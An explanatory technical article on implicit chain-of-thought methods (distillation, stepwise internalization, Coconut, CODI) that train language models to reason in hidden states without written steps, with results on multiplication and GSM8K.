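# Implicit chain of thought: training language models to reason in hidden states instead of written steps

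## What is implicit chain of thought, and why try it?

Implicit chain of thought is a way of training a language model to reason without writing out its steps. The training data contain worked steps, but the finished model goes straight from question to answer. Any intermediate work it does happens inside the network. *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (Deng, Prasad and colleagues, 2023) named the idea and presented the first working system.

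The name comes from "chain of thought" (CoT), the usual term for the intermediate steps a model writes before its answer. Language models do much better on many problems when they write these steps, largely because of how they compute.

### Two directions of computation

A language model processes text as tokens, which are short pieces of text. A token can be a word, part of a word or, in the arithmetic data below, a single digit. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new vector for every token, using the previous layer's vectors for that token and the tokens before it. These vectors are called hidden states. The model uses the last token's hidden state at the top layer to compute a probability for every possible next token. The whole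 computation, from tokens to probabilities, is called a forward pass.

Deng and colleagues call computation up through the layers "vertical" and computation from one generated token to the next "horizontal". The number of layers is fixed, no matter how hard the question is. GPT-2 Small, the smallest of the OpenAI models in their experiments, has 12 layers, GPT-2 Medium has 24 and the largest GPT-3 has 96. Within a pass, layer 6 can use what layer 5 computed at the same or an earlier position, but no layer can use the output of a layer above it. A layer can do many computations in parallel, but a series of steps that each depend on the previous one has to be spread over successive layers.

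Writing a token gets around this. The token becomes input to the next pass, which can build on that result with all its layers. A model that writes 70 tokens of working gets 70 more passes, each with access to everything written so far.

He, Fan and colleagues (2026) formalize this picture as theorems in *Ceiling of a Task*. They treat a forward pass as a circuit of constant depth, which gets wider with longer inputs but not deeper. Any fixed number of passes is still a circuit of constant depth. It follows that, on tasks they call serial, a model without the content of its chain has a maximum accuracy below 100%, however it is trained. In their test tasks, the model must give the combined result of a string of operations, such as rearrangements of five objects. Small transformers that write down the running result solve every length from 8 to 128. Those that answer directly do well only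 on short strings, though adding layers increases the length at which their accuracy collapses.

These theorems apply to inputs that grow without limit. They don't rule out solving problems of a fixed size, such as five-digit multiplication, without written steps. For these problems, it is an open question whether training can fit the necessary computation into the model's layers, and implicit chain of thought is an attempt to do so.

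### Three ways from question to answer

Deng and colleagues write x for the question, z for the intermediate steps and y for the answer. If x is 12 × 3, then z might be 6 + 30 and y is 36. All three methods aim to model P(y | x), the probability of an answer given the question, but they handle z differently.

**No CoT** leaves out z. The model trains on question-answer pairs and learns P(y | x) directly. The 2023 paper compares this to teaching pupils long multiplication without showing them the working.

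**Explicit CoT** trains the model to produce the steps and then the answer, which splits the task into two factors:

P(y, z | x) = P(z | x) · P(y | x, z)

The first factor covers writing the steps from the question, and the second covers getting the answer from the question and the steps. Each is easier than going straight from the question to the answer. At inference time, the model has to generate z itself, so a mistake in the steps usually carries over into the answer.

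**Implicit CoT** uses z in training but does not write it in use. Internal states, written ẑ, stand in for the steps:

P(y | x) ≈ ∫ P(ẑ | x) · P(y | x, ẑ) dẑ

The integral replaces a particular written chain with all the internal states the network might pass through, each weighted by its probability. In an ordinary transformer, the question determines the hidden states, so in practice the integral reduces to the single ẑ that the network computes.

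A no-CoT model and an implicit-CoT model both take a question and output an answer without written steps. *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (Deng, Choi and Shieber, 2024) distinguishes them by their training. Written steps serve as supervision during training, because they show the model what to compute on the way to the answer, and as a scratchpad during use. The model no longer needs the supervision once training ends, and the hypothesis behind implicit CoT, which the paper states clearly, is that hidden states can replace the scratchpad.

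The most practical reason to try implicit CoT is speed. Each written token requires a forward pass, and on the 2023 datasets explicit CoT multiplied the number of generated tokens by 5 to 30. Deng and colleagues also hoped that a model free of human conventions might find more efficient methods. One limitation they list is that people can no longer read the steps.

The 2023 method used knowledge distillation, in which a student network learns to reproduce what a teacher network computes. Engineers mostly use distillation to compress a large model into a small one, but this method used it to transfer a teacher's horizontal reasoning into the layers of other networks. The 2024 method, stepwise internalization, needs no teacher and deletes the written steps a few tokens at a time during training.

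### The two test tasks

Both papers use the same two kinds of problem. One is multiplying two n-digit numbers, written n×n, where an answer counts as correct only if every digit is right. The 2023 paper took 4×4 and 5×5 problems from BIG-bench, a public collection of tests for language models, and generated 808,000 random training problems for each size.

The steps follow the long multiplication taught in school, multiplying the first number by each digit of the second and keeping a running sum. A smaller case, 917 × 412, shows the format.

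| Step | Ordinary notation | In the training data |
|---|---|---|
| 917 × 2 | 1834 | 4 3 8 1 |
| 917 × 10 | 9170 | 0 7 1 9 0 |
| Running sum | 11004 | ( 4 0 0 1 1 ) |
| 917 × 400 | 366800 | 0 0 8 6 6 3 |
| Product | 377804 | 4 0 8 7 7 3 |

Every number is written backwards, with the units digit first, because carries move from right to left. The final 4 of 377804 needs only the last digit of each factor: 7 × 2 = 14, write 4, carry 1. The leading 3 depends on carries from all the columns to its right. A model generates from left to right, so in ordinary notation it would have to write the leading digit before any of the others. Reversing the digits lets it work in the same order as a pupil. The steps take about 47 tokens for 4×4 problems and about 75 for 5×5 problems, while the answer alone takes 9 and 11.

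The other task is GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems. In one, Tom buys games for $200, their value triples, and he sells 40% of them. How much does the sale bring in? Written as equations, the steps are 200\*3=600 and 600\*.4=240, so the answer is 240. Deng and colleagues trained their explicit-CoT models on steps in full sentences, which earlier work had found to give better results. For the implicit method they kept only the equations, since longer chains generally needed more layers.

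GSM8K has only about 7,000 training problems, too few for the method, so the team used GPT-4 to write more. Each of 80,000 prompts showed GPT-4 five training problems and asked for five new ones. The team then removed malformed problems and those whose steps did not end in the stated answer. The resulting training set, GSM8K-Aug, has about 378,000 problems. A solution that was wrong but consistent would pass this filter. Such errors cannot inflate the scores, though, because the test problems are the original GSM8K ones.

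Multiplication requires no understanding of language, and each problem has a single correct chain of steps. With a word problem, a model has to understand the text first, and several orders of steps may lead to the same answer.

### The gap in 2023 and since

Deng and colleagues tested GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, on both tasks. They gave it five worked examples in the prompt and either asked for the answer immediately or let the model write out steps first.

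| Task | GPT-4 without steps | GPT-4 with steps |
|---|---|---|
| 4×4 multiplication | 4% | 77% |
| 5×5 multiplication | 0% | 44% |
| GSM8K | 44% | 91% |

GPT-4 used digits in ordinary order, while the small models trained on reversed digits, so their multiplication scores aren't directly comparable. GPT-4 also scored 44% on GSM8K without writing out steps, which surprised the researchers. They suspected either that test problems had leaked into its training data or that the ability comes with scale.

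These figures are now out of date. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested recent models on 4-digit multiplication problems in ordinary notation and made them answer immediately. Qwen3.5-397B, a model with public weights, got 90.6% right. On this task, most of the gap that motivated the 2023 work has closed without any published method for internalizing steps. It is hard to say whether such models count as no CoT or implicit CoT, because they answer without written steps but their training text surely contains many worked solutions.

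The same Qwen model did much worse on longer calculations, scoring close to zero on arithmetic expressions with five to seven nested operations. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, ran a similar test with small integers. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the best immediate-answer score, 68%, when the problem was repeated ten times in the prompt. It scored 53% when the problem was stated once. GPT-4 scored below 11% either way.

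For something closer to word problems, Greenblatt assembled 907 fairly easy competition questions, mostly from American middle-school contests. Older benchmarks were no use for this. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80 to 90% on several of them without writing a step, and its success had no relation to how hard the problems were, which strongly suggests that it had memorized answers. On the new set the immediate-answer scores were:

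- Gemini 3 Pro: 47%
- Claude Opus 4.5: 45%, or 51% when the prompt contained the problem five times
- GPT-5.2: 27%
- GPT-4: 17%

With written reasoning, Opus 4.5 solved 91%. Direct answering has therefore improved a great deal since GPT-4, but here it still trailed written reasoning by at least 40 points. The model's performance without written steps is also uneven. Opus 4.5 correctly counted the ways to handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles in pairs (105), but it gave the wrong count of three-digit palindromes that are multiples of 11 (the correct answer is 8).

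Other measurements also show that models do better with written reasoning. In experiments by He and colleagues, open reasoning models, which are trained specifically to write long chains, had their chains erased before they answered. Accuracy on two sets of competition problems fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. This drop probably overstates how much written reasoning helps, because nothing in these models' training prepares them to answer without it. In an April 2026 risk assessment of its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic compared time horizons with and without written reasoning. The time horizon is how long a person takes to solve maths problems of which the model solves half, and it was much longer with written reasoning.

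The clearest sign of a limit on depth comes from questions that chain facts together. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) asked models questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. Answering takes two steps, and the second cannot start until the first is done. Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of two-step questions and 34% of three-step ones, compared with 9.7% and 3.9% for GPT-4. The Gemini scores are somewhat uncertain because Google offers no way to switch off the model's reasoning, so Greenblatt had to suppress it with a workaround. They also drop to 46% and 18% without a string of meaningless extra tokens after the question. On four-step questions, every model was at or near chance.

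## How did the 2023 method distil written steps into hidden states, and how well did it work?

The 2023 distillation method starts with a teacher, a GPT-2 model that Deng and colleagues fine-tuned to write the steps and then the answer. As the teacher writes the steps, its hidden states carry information about them. The method trains two more networks to use that information without the written steps. An emulator predicts some of the teacher's hidden states from the question alone, and a student turns the predicted states into an answer. The finished system uses only the emulator and the student.

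Training has three stages, which the paper names "Mind-Reading the Teacher", "Thought Emulation" and "Couple and Optimize".

### Stage one: answering from the teacher's states

For each problem, the teacher's hidden states over the written steps form a grid, with a row for each of the teacher's L layers and a column for each of the T step tokens. A 4×4 multiplication takes about 47 step tokens, so the 12 layers of GPT-2 Small produce about 12 × 47 = 564 vectors. The emulator makes its predictions at a single position, where it has only one hidden state per layer, so Deng and colleagues kept one vector from each row of the grid.

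They chose vectors along the diagonal, so that higher layers go with later tokens. For layer l, the formula for the column is

t_l = min(⌊1 + Δ(l − 1)⌋, T)

Here Δ is the spacing between columns, the brackets mean rounding down, and the minimum keeps the index from running past the end of the chain. For multiplication, the spacing that worked best stretches the diagonal over the whole chain, Δ = (T − 1)/(L − 1). With 47 tokens and 12 layers, this is 46/11, or about 4.2. Layer 1 gets token 1, layer 2 gets token 5 (5.18 rounded down) and layer 3 gets token 9. The full list is 1, 5, 9, 13, 17, 21, 26, 30, 34, 38, 42, 47.

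The vectors along the diagonal are meant to get gradually harder to predict. The first comes from a separator token before the steps, so there is little to predict. Each later vector reflects more of the written steps, but the emulator also has more layers to compute it. The last vector comes from the top layer at the end of the chain, and ideally contains enough information for the teacher to start its answer.

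The student has as many layers as the teacher, and the selected vectors replace its hidden states, layer by layer, at the position just after the question. States from higher layers tend to be larger, so before the replacement the method rescales every vector to mean zero and standard deviation one. A small trainable network then adapts each vector to the student. The teacher's weights stay fixed while the student learns to produce the answer.

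Other selections from the grid did worse. These are validation accuracies for GPT-2 Small on 4×4 multiplication:

- Diagonal: 100.0%
- Top row: 84.4%
- Bottom row: 57.6%
- First column: 29.9%

The first column serves as a control because it holds the states of all 12 layers at the separator token, before the teacher has processed any step. A student given only these vectors does about as well as GPT-2 Small with no CoT, which scores 29% on the test problems. The diagonal's advantage must therefore come from the teacher's states as it processes the written steps.

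### Stage two: predicting the states from the question

When the system is in use there is no written chain, so there are no teacher states to copy. The emulator has to predict them from the question. It has the same number of layers as the teacher and outputs one vector ẑ_l at each layer, just after the question. Training minimizes the squared distance to the teacher's vectors:

Σ_l ‖z_l − ẑ_l‖²

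This works for multiplication, where every problem has exactly one correct chain. Word problems are harder because the same step can be written in different ways. In the paper's example, Asumi has 30 history books and 25 literature books, and the question is how many books there are in total. The written step could be 30+25 or 25+30, and the two versions produce different hidden states in the teacher. The emulator's only input is the question, which doesn't indicate which version the training example uses. If both versions are equally common, the prediction with the smallest squared error is the average of their hidden states, (z_l⁽¹⁾ + z_l⁽²⁾)/2. For example, if one number in the vector is 2 for the first version and −2 for the second, the emulator would learn to predict 0, which matches neither.

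Deng and colleagues replaced the single prediction with a mixture. At each layer, the emulator gives a probability for every possible label c and a separate predicted vector for each label:

P(ẑ_l) = Σ_c P(ẑ_l | c) · P(c)

Each component is a normal distribution around its predicted vector. In principle, training could discover by itself which examples belong together. In practice it used only a few of the components, a common failure called mode collapse. The team fixed this by using the step token itself as the label. A chain that begins with 30 trains the component labelled "30", and a chain that begins with 25 trains the one labelled "25", so the two are never averaged. The loss at each layer becomes

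½‖z_l − f(h_l, c_l)‖² − log P(c_l = the step token at t_l)

where h_l is the emulator's own hidden state and f computes the predicted vector from that state and the label. The first term rewards a good vector for the correct label, and the second rewards giving that label a high probability.

The label chosen at one layer also has to affect the layers above. In an ordinary transformer it would not, because h_l contains no information about which component was chosen. Deng and colleagues therefore added an LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, between the layers of the emulator's GPT-2. The LSTM passes each predicted vector up to the next layer and can also use the vectors predicted at lower layers.

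On GSM8K, the mixture raised GPT-2 Small's validation accuracy from 11.2% to 20.2%. Without it, the system was no better than the same model with no CoT, which scored 13% on the test set.

### Stage three: training on answers alone

The last stage connects the emulator to the student and trains the system to give the correct answer a high probability. This stage uses no written steps, and its loss has no term that keeps the predicted states close to the teacher's.

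Ideally the system would use only the most probable label at each layer, but a hard choice blocks the gradients that training depends on. Deng and colleagues approximated this choice within the mixture by raising each probability to the 20th power and rescaling (a softmax with temperature 0.05). If two labels have probabilities of 60% and 40%, the first then gets more than 99.9% of the weight.

For multiplication, the team trained both networks in this stage. On GSM8K the combined system overfitted, so they froze the student and trained only the emulator.

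This further training raised GPT-2 Medium's validation accuracy on GSM8K from 9.4%, when the two networks were connected without it, to 21.9%. When the team froze the emulator and trained only the student, accuracy reached only 13.0%. The 9.4% figure comes from the paper's main text, but the caption of an appendix table gives 11.2% for the same system and uses 9.4% for a different measurement, described below.

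By either figure, the system did worse before this stage than GPT-2 Medium trained on answers with no CoT, which scored 17% on the test set. The improvement came once the emulator was free to depart from the teacher's states, so it is hard to say how much the distillation itself contributes on word problems. Deng and colleagues do not report the obvious control, which would be to train the same pair of networks on answers from the start, skipping the first two stages.

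### Accuracy and speed

The main results compare models fine-tuned on the same sets of problems. The team trained no implicit version of GPT-2 Large.

| Model | Method | 4×4 | 5×5 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small (12 layers) | No CoT | 29% | 1% | 13% |
| | Implicit CoT | 97% | 10% | 20% |
| | Explicit CoT | 100% | 100% | 41% |
| GPT-2 Medium (24 layers) | No CoT | 76% | 2% | 17% |
| | Implicit CoT | 96% | 96% | 22% |
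| | Explicit CoT | 100% | 100% | 44% |
| GPT-2 Large (36 layers) | No CoT | 34% | 1% | 13% |
| | Explicit CoT | 100% | 99% | 45% |

The method works best on 5×5 multiplication, where it raises GPT-2 Medium's accuracy from 2% to 96%. On word problems it gains five points over no CoT, but explicit CoT is still twice as accurate. Deng and colleagues suggest that the gap remains because GPT-2's pretraining prepared it for horizontal reasoning, in which steps are written out token by token, and because 24 layers may be too few for the number of steps.

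On 5×5 multiplication problems, GPT-2 Medium solved 4.3 problems per second with implicit CoT and 0.8 with explicit CoT, or 73% and 14% of its speed with no CoT. But GPT-2 Small with explicit CoT got every product right at 1.5 problems per second. Compared with that smaller model, GPT-2 Medium with implicit CoT was a little less than three times as fast and a few percentage points less accurate.

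The remaining slowdown relative to no CoT comes from the emulator, a second network that has to run before the student can answer. Deng and colleagues say the emulator's computation could in theory run in parallel, but they did not implement this. Stepwise internalization later removed both the emulator and the slowdown.

### From readable steps to unrelated words

The mixture labels are ordinary tokens, so reading the most probable label at each layer as text gives a view of what the emulator is doing. With Δ = 1, layer 1 corresponds to the first step token, layer 2 to the second, and so on. Deng and colleagues read the labels for GPT-2 Medium on GSM8K before and after the third stage. Before stage three, the labels for a problem with the steps 10\*2=20 and 10+20=30 matched both equations. For another problem, whose last step is 40-32=8, the labels matched the first two equations, but the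 last was garbled as "32- initiated=14". After stage three, the labels for both problems began "rewrite HELPonialrunnerGreek 6 inscribedidget Store".

Before joint training, the labels are recognizable arithmetic with some mistakes, and taking the answer directly from them gives 9.4% accuracy. After it, the labels are unrelated words and fragments, and the same procedure gives 0%, even though the system's accuracy has roughly doubled.

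Deng and colleagues conclude that the model's internal reasoning may now differ from a human's. They list the loss of transparency first among the limitations.

The change in the labels is weaker evidence about the reasoning. The third stage no longer trains the labels to match step tokens, so they can lose their meaning even if the vectors still encode the intermediate results. All four examples begin with the same run of words, which suggests that the early labels no longer depend on the problem. If so, the information that distinguishes one problem from another must be elsewhere in the vectors. Researchers could look for it with a probe, a simple model trained to read a chosen quantity from hidden states, but the 2023 paper includes no such test.

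### How far the comparisons can be trusted

According to the abstract, the approach solves tasks that were previously not solvable without explicit CoT. This is too strong for 4×4 multiplication, where GPT-2 Medium already got 76% with no CoT. The claim fits 5×5 better, at least for GPT-2 models trained on this data. But the paper also mentions MathGLM, a 2-billion-parameter model that reached 90% on 5×5 after training on 50 million examples, starting with easier ones. Deng and colleagues list MathGLM under no CoT in their 2024 follow-up. A 100-million-parameter version, smaller than GPT-2 Small, got 56%.

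Shen, Bubeck and colleagues (2023) published a stronger counterexample, *Positional Description Matters for Transformers Arithmetic*, in the same month as the distillation paper. They trained a 12-layer GPT-2 Small from random weights on 300,000 multiplication problems, with no written steps at any stage, and it got 100% on 5×5. The training set mixed numbers of one to five digits. The model's accuracy came mostly from two changes to the format, which were writing the product backwards and adding zeros so that every factor had five digits and every product ten. With the product reversed but no added zeros, the model scored 28% on 4×4 and 2% on 5×5, almost exactly what Deng and colleagues found for GPT-2 Small with no CoT.

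The padding matters because it gives easy and hard problems the same layout, so a rule learned on small numbers also works on large ones. Deng and colleagues trained only on full-length numbers, so their no-CoT models had no easy cases to learn from. These models probably failed on 5×5 more because of the choice of training problems than because they lacked written steps. Shen and colleagues also trained for much longer, with 300 passes through the data compared with 40. Still, a small model could learn to multiply five-digit numbers directly without distillation.

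The no-CoT scores also look unstable. On 4×4, accuracy goes from 29% to 76% and back down to 34% as the model grows, which is hard to explain by size. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025), a 12-layer model trained directly on the same task stayed below 1%. Deng and colleagues don't report repeated runs with different random seeds, so we can't tell how much of the variation is due to chance. This uncertainty hardly matters for a jump from 2% to 96%, but it matters more for the five-point gain on GSM8K, which is about 60 more correct answers on about 1,300 test problems. That gain is larger than the choice of test problems would usually produce by chance, but a different seed might change it.

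Two further differences complicate the GSM8K comparison:

- **Steps.** The full sentences in the explicit-CoT chains come to a median of 59 tokens, against about 21 for the bare equations that the implicit method's teacher saw. Part of explicit CoT's slowness on word problems therefore comes from its wordier steps.
- **Training time.** The no-CoT models trained for 15 passes through the data. The implicit system had 15 for the student, 30 for the emulator and 20 for the two together, on top of the teacher's training.

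The method also needs a lot of data, possibly because pretrained models have to work in an unfamiliar way. The 808,000 problems for each size of multiplication were easy to generate because a short program can write out the steps, but generating word problems required GPT-4.

### Is the number of layers the limit?

GPT-2 Small's accuracy drops from 97% on 4×4 multiplication to 10% on 5×5, while GPT-2 Medium's stays at 96%. Deng and colleagues suggest that implicit CoT may need enough layers for the intermediate calculations. This fits the idea that the model reasons vertically, from layer to layer, but the comparison can't establish it because GPT-2 Medium is also wider and has about three times as many parameters.

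Other results show that 12 layers are enough for 5×5 multiplication. Shen and colleagues' 12-layer model solved it, and GPT-2 Small, which also has 12 layers, reached 95% when Deng and colleagues trained it with stepwise internalization in 2024. Using the same method, Bai and colleagues needed only two layers to get 100% on 4×4. GPT-2 Small's 10% on 5×5 therefore reflects how the 2023 method trained it.

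The number of layers may still matter for a narrower reason, which is that too few layers give the student too little information from the teacher, whether or not they could do the calculation. The method copies one vector per layer, so the number of layers determines how closely it can sample the teacher's chain. For 4×4 problems, GPT-2 Small takes a state about every 4 tokens. For 5×5 problems, which have 75 step tokens, the gap grows to almost 7, while GPT-2 Medium's 24 layers keep it near 3. GPT-2 Small on 5×5 problems has the widest gap and is the only combination that failed.

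On GSM8K, doubling the layers added only two points. The best spacing was 2 for GPT-2 Small and 1 for GPT-2 Medium, so the diagonal ends around the 24th token in both models. The median equation chain in the test set is also 24 tokens long, so in roughly half of the problems the chain continues beyond the last state the method would sample.

Later studies of other tasks and training methods have had mixed results on depth. Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning through Internalization* that wider models internalize steps more successfully than deeper ones with the same number of parameters. But *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) found that reliability on logical deduction problems depends mainly on the number of layers.

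## How did later methods internalize the steps?

In 2024, Deng and colleagues replaced the teacher, emulator and student with a single model and a schedule for deleting text. Their method, stepwise internalization, starts with a model that already writes its steps before the answer. Training then removes the steps one token at a time, starting from the left, until the model goes straight from question to answer.

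### Deleting the steps

The paper's small example is 12 × 34. Long multiplication splits it into 12 × 4 = 48 and 12 × 30 = 360, which add up to 408. With the digits reversed, the question is 2 1 × 4 3, the steps are 8 4 + 0 6 3 and the answer is 8 0 4.

| Stage | Steps the model still writes | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 4 + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 1 | 4 + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 2 | + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 3 | 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
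| 4 | 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 5 | 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 6 | none | 8 0 4 |

At stage 0, the model can get the first digit of the answer by adding the written 8 and 0. From stage 1, the 8 is gone, so the model has to work out 2 × 4 internally. At each stage the model does a little more of the work internally and still uses the remaining written steps for the rest.

If the chain has m tokens, z₁ to z_m, the loss at training step t is

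−log P(y, z_{1+min(s(t), m)}, …, z_m | x)

where s(t) is the number of tokens removed so far. When s(t) reaches m, only the answer y is left and the loss is the same as for no CoT. The schedule is linear:

s(t) = ⌊Δ · t / T⌋

T is the number of training steps in one pass through the data (an epoch), and Δ is the number of tokens to remove per epoch. Deng and colleagues used Δ = 8, so with 808,000 multiplication problems, the model trains on about 101,000 problems between deletions.

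Each deletion changes the loss abruptly, which made early experiments unstable. Two additions helped. The first was to reset the running averages of past squared gradients that the optimizer, AdamW, uses to scale the update to each weight. The team reset them after every deletion because they were computed from the old loss.

The second addition, removal smoothing, exposes the model to the next stage early by removing s(t) + o tokens, where o is a random whole number with P(o) ∝ exp(−λo). With λ = 4, o is zero about 98% of the time, and the method removes at least one extra token in the other 2% of cases.

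### What stepwise internalization achieved

On multiplication, the method took GPT-2 Small well past the 2023 distillation method:

| GPT-2 Small | 4×4 | 5×5 | 7×7 | 9×9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No CoT | 29% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| 2023 distillation | 97% | 10% | – | – |
| Stepwise internalization | 100% | 95% | 95% | 99% |
| Explicit CoT | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Step tokens in explicit CoT | 46 | 74 | 148 | 246 |

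The finished model is as fast as a no-CoT model, which on 9×9 makes it about 11 times faster than explicit CoT.

GPT-2 Small could not internalize the whole chain for 11×11-digit multiplication, and its accuracy fell to zero when all the steps were removed. But a checkpoint saved partway through training, when only some of the steps had been removed, got over 70% of the problems right at four times the speed of explicit CoT.

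Shen, Bubeck and colleagues (2023) had already trained a GPT-2 Small to multiply numbers of up to 14 digits by changing the data rather than using written steps. Deng and colleagues reply that this approach is specific to arithmetic, while stepwise internalization can in principle work for any task that comes with written steps.

Word problems are a test of that generality, and the results are mixed:

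| GSM8K | No CoT | Stepwise internalization | Explicit CoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 13% | 30% | 41% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 17% | 35% | 44% |
| Phi-3 (3.8 billion parameters) | 28% | 31% | 74% |
| Mistral 7B | 38% | 51% | 68% |

Mistral's 51% is better than GPT-4's 44% without steps, though GPT-4 was not fine-tuned for the task. Both GPT-2 models gained far more than they had from distillation. Phi-3 gained almost nothing and ended up one point ahead of GPT-2 Small, which is about a thirtieth of its size, even though Phi-3 was the best of the four when it could write its steps.

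### How training fails

Even the full method is fragile. On 7×7 multiplication, validation accuracy fell to zero during training before it recovered. Without removal smoothing, accuracy collapsed after about 50 deletions and did not recover. The same thing happened after about 100 deletions without the optimizer resets. Removing 16 tokens per epoch instead of 8 also prevented the model from recovering.

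The random seed matters too. Deng and colleagues show two 9×9 runs that differ only in their seed, both removing the usual 8 tokens per epoch. One solved the task after all the steps were gone, but the other's accuracy dropped and never recovered. The 99% in the table is therefore what a successful run can reach, and two runs are too few to estimate how often training succeeds.

Slower removal is safer but takes more training. The chain for n×n multiplication has about 3n² tokens, so removing 8 tokens per epoch takes 6 epochs for a 4×4 chain and 31 for a 9×9 one.

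Removing tokens from the right instead of the left worked much worse. Deng and colleagues suspect that this is because of which token positions the model can use for the hidden computation. Early steps depend mostly on the question, so the model can spread their computation over all the question's tokens. Late steps depend on earlier ones. If the model still writes out the early steps, it can only start computing the missing late steps afterward, when just a few positions remain before the answer.

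The 2023 method confines the reasoning to a single column of hidden states, while stepwise internalization lets the model use every input position. For 9×9 multiplication, the question has 19 tokens, so a 12-layer model has 228 hidden states to work with before it writes anything, compared with 12 in a single column. This may partly explain why GPT-2 Small failed on 5×5 multiplication with the 2023 method but succeeded with stepwise internalization, although the training also differs in other ways.

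### Why gradual removal can find what direct training misses

After stepwise internalization, a model has the same architecture and loss function as a no-CoT model. Direct training could in principle reach the same weights, so any difference in performance must come from the path training takes. In *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) prove that removing the steps gradually can produce such a difference on a problem called k-parity.

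In k-parity, the input is a list of n numbers, b₁ to b_n, each +1 or −1. A secret set S contains k of the n positions, and the answer is the product of the numbers at those positions:

y = ∏_{j∈S} b_j

The model has to discover S from examples, and with n = 30 and k = 16 there are about 145 million possible sets. This is hard because even a guess with 15 of 16 positions right and one wrong gives a product that matches the true answer only half the time, which is no better than chance. Gradient descent relies on small improvements, and here there are almost none. Huang and colleagues cite a theorem by Juno Kim and Taiji Suzuki showing that gradient-based training on answers alone can't do much better than chance if the number of examples and updates grows only polynomially in n.

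Written steps break the problem into a tree of products, each of only two numbers. If the four secret positions hold +1, −1, −1 and −1, the first pair multiplies to −1 and the second to +1, and these two products multiply to the answer, −1. For k = 16, the tree has 8 products at its lowest level, then 4, 2 and 1, for a total of 15. Thirty inputs form only 435 pairs, and the right pair predicts its product perfectly, so training has a signal to follow.

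Huang and colleagues remove a whole level of the tree at each stage, a schedule they call Log-ICoT. This takes log₂ k stages, whereas removing the products one at a time would take k − 1. For k = 16, that is 4 stages instead of 15.

In the first stage, the model is given all the products, and its first layer learns which pairs to multiply. The second stage blanks out the 8 products at the lowest level. By then the first layer can compute them and put them in the blank positions, so the second layer receives the same values as before. It then has to learn which pairs of those values to multiply, as the first layer did in the previous stage. The argument repeats up the tree, with one layer per level.

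The first cut removes more than half of the chain, but the products within a level don't depend on each other, so one layer can compute them all in parallel. A cut of the same size through a chain of dependent steps would need several new layers of computation at once. The result is therefore compatible with Deng and colleagues' finding that fast removal fails.

The theorem states that a transformer with log₂ k layers learns k-parity this way with high probability, using one gradient step per stage and slightly more than n² examples per step. In an experiment with n = 30 and k = 16, a four-layer model reached 100% validation accuracy after 2,000 training steps. Its loss jumped at each new stage and quickly fell back. In the trained model, each layer's attention went almost entirely to the two numbers it had to multiply.

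To make the proof possible, Huang and colleagues built a lot of the solution into the model:

- An attention mask encodes the levels of the tree, so that each product's position can look only at lower levels.
- Fixed gates assign each level to its own layer.
- A fixed function does the multiplying, in place of the small trainable networks in a normal transformer.
- Training changes only the attention weights and rounds them to whole numbers after each step, which keeps finished layers from drifting.

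The model only has to learn which numbers to pair. The blanks also stay in the sequence as working space, whereas Deng and colleagues' method shortens the sequence. So the proof shows that gradual removal can turn a practically impossible search into a series of easy ones, but it doesn't explain how GPT-2 learned 9×9 multiplication. Huang and colleagues also note that ordinary reasoning has no ready-made tree, so applying Log-ICoT to a language model would require a rule for dividing the chain into stages.

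### Keeping the passes and dropping the words

Stepwise internalization removes both the written steps and the extra forward passes that came with them. Another family of methods keeps some of those passes. After the question, the model feeds its last hidden state from the top layer back in as the next input, without choosing a word. Each vector fed back this way, called a continuous thought, gives the model another forward pass, as a written token would.

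Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) introduced this approach as **Coconut** in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*. They borrowed the gradual schedule from stepwise internalization, but replaced the written steps with continuous thoughts instead of only deleting them. On word problems, each stage replaces one more step with two thoughts. After three stages, a final stage deletes any remaining steps, and the model answers after six thoughts. The loss covers only the remaining text, so nothing forces a thought to resemble the step it replaced.

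GPT-2 trained this way got 34.1% on GSM8K, compared with 16.5% for no CoT and 42.9% for explicit CoT. Variants of the experiment show where the gain came from:

- Six thoughts without the gradual schedule: 14.4%
- The gradual schedule with no thoughts: 21.6%
- The gradual schedule with a fixed "pause" token in place of each thought: 24.1%

The extra passes therefore didn't help without guidance from the written steps. With that guidance, feeding results back helped much more than blank space did. But stepwise internalization gets 30% with no extra passes. It outperforms the 21.6% variant because it removes tokens more gradually. This finer schedule raised accuracy nearly as much as six continuous thoughts did, and Hao and colleagues left combining the two to future work.

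Coconut's best-known result is on ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles in which the model has to find a path through statements about made-up categories. Coconut scored 97.0%, compared with 77.5% for explicit CoT. Continuous thoughts can't be the main reason, since stepwise internalization scored 98.2% without them. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026) tested this directly by replacing each thought with the average thought for its position. The thoughts turned out to carry no useful information on ProsQA, although replacing them lowered accuracy on GSM8K-Aug by 6 to 32 points, depending on the model and method.

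**CODI**, from Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, drops the gradual schedule and returns to distillation, this time within one model. The same weights learn two tasks together. As teacher, the model writes the steps and the answer. As student, it produces six continuous thoughts and then the answer. A third loss links the two at a single token, the colon in "The answer is:", just before the answer begins:

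L_KD = (1/M) Σ_l |h_l(teacher) − h_l(student)|

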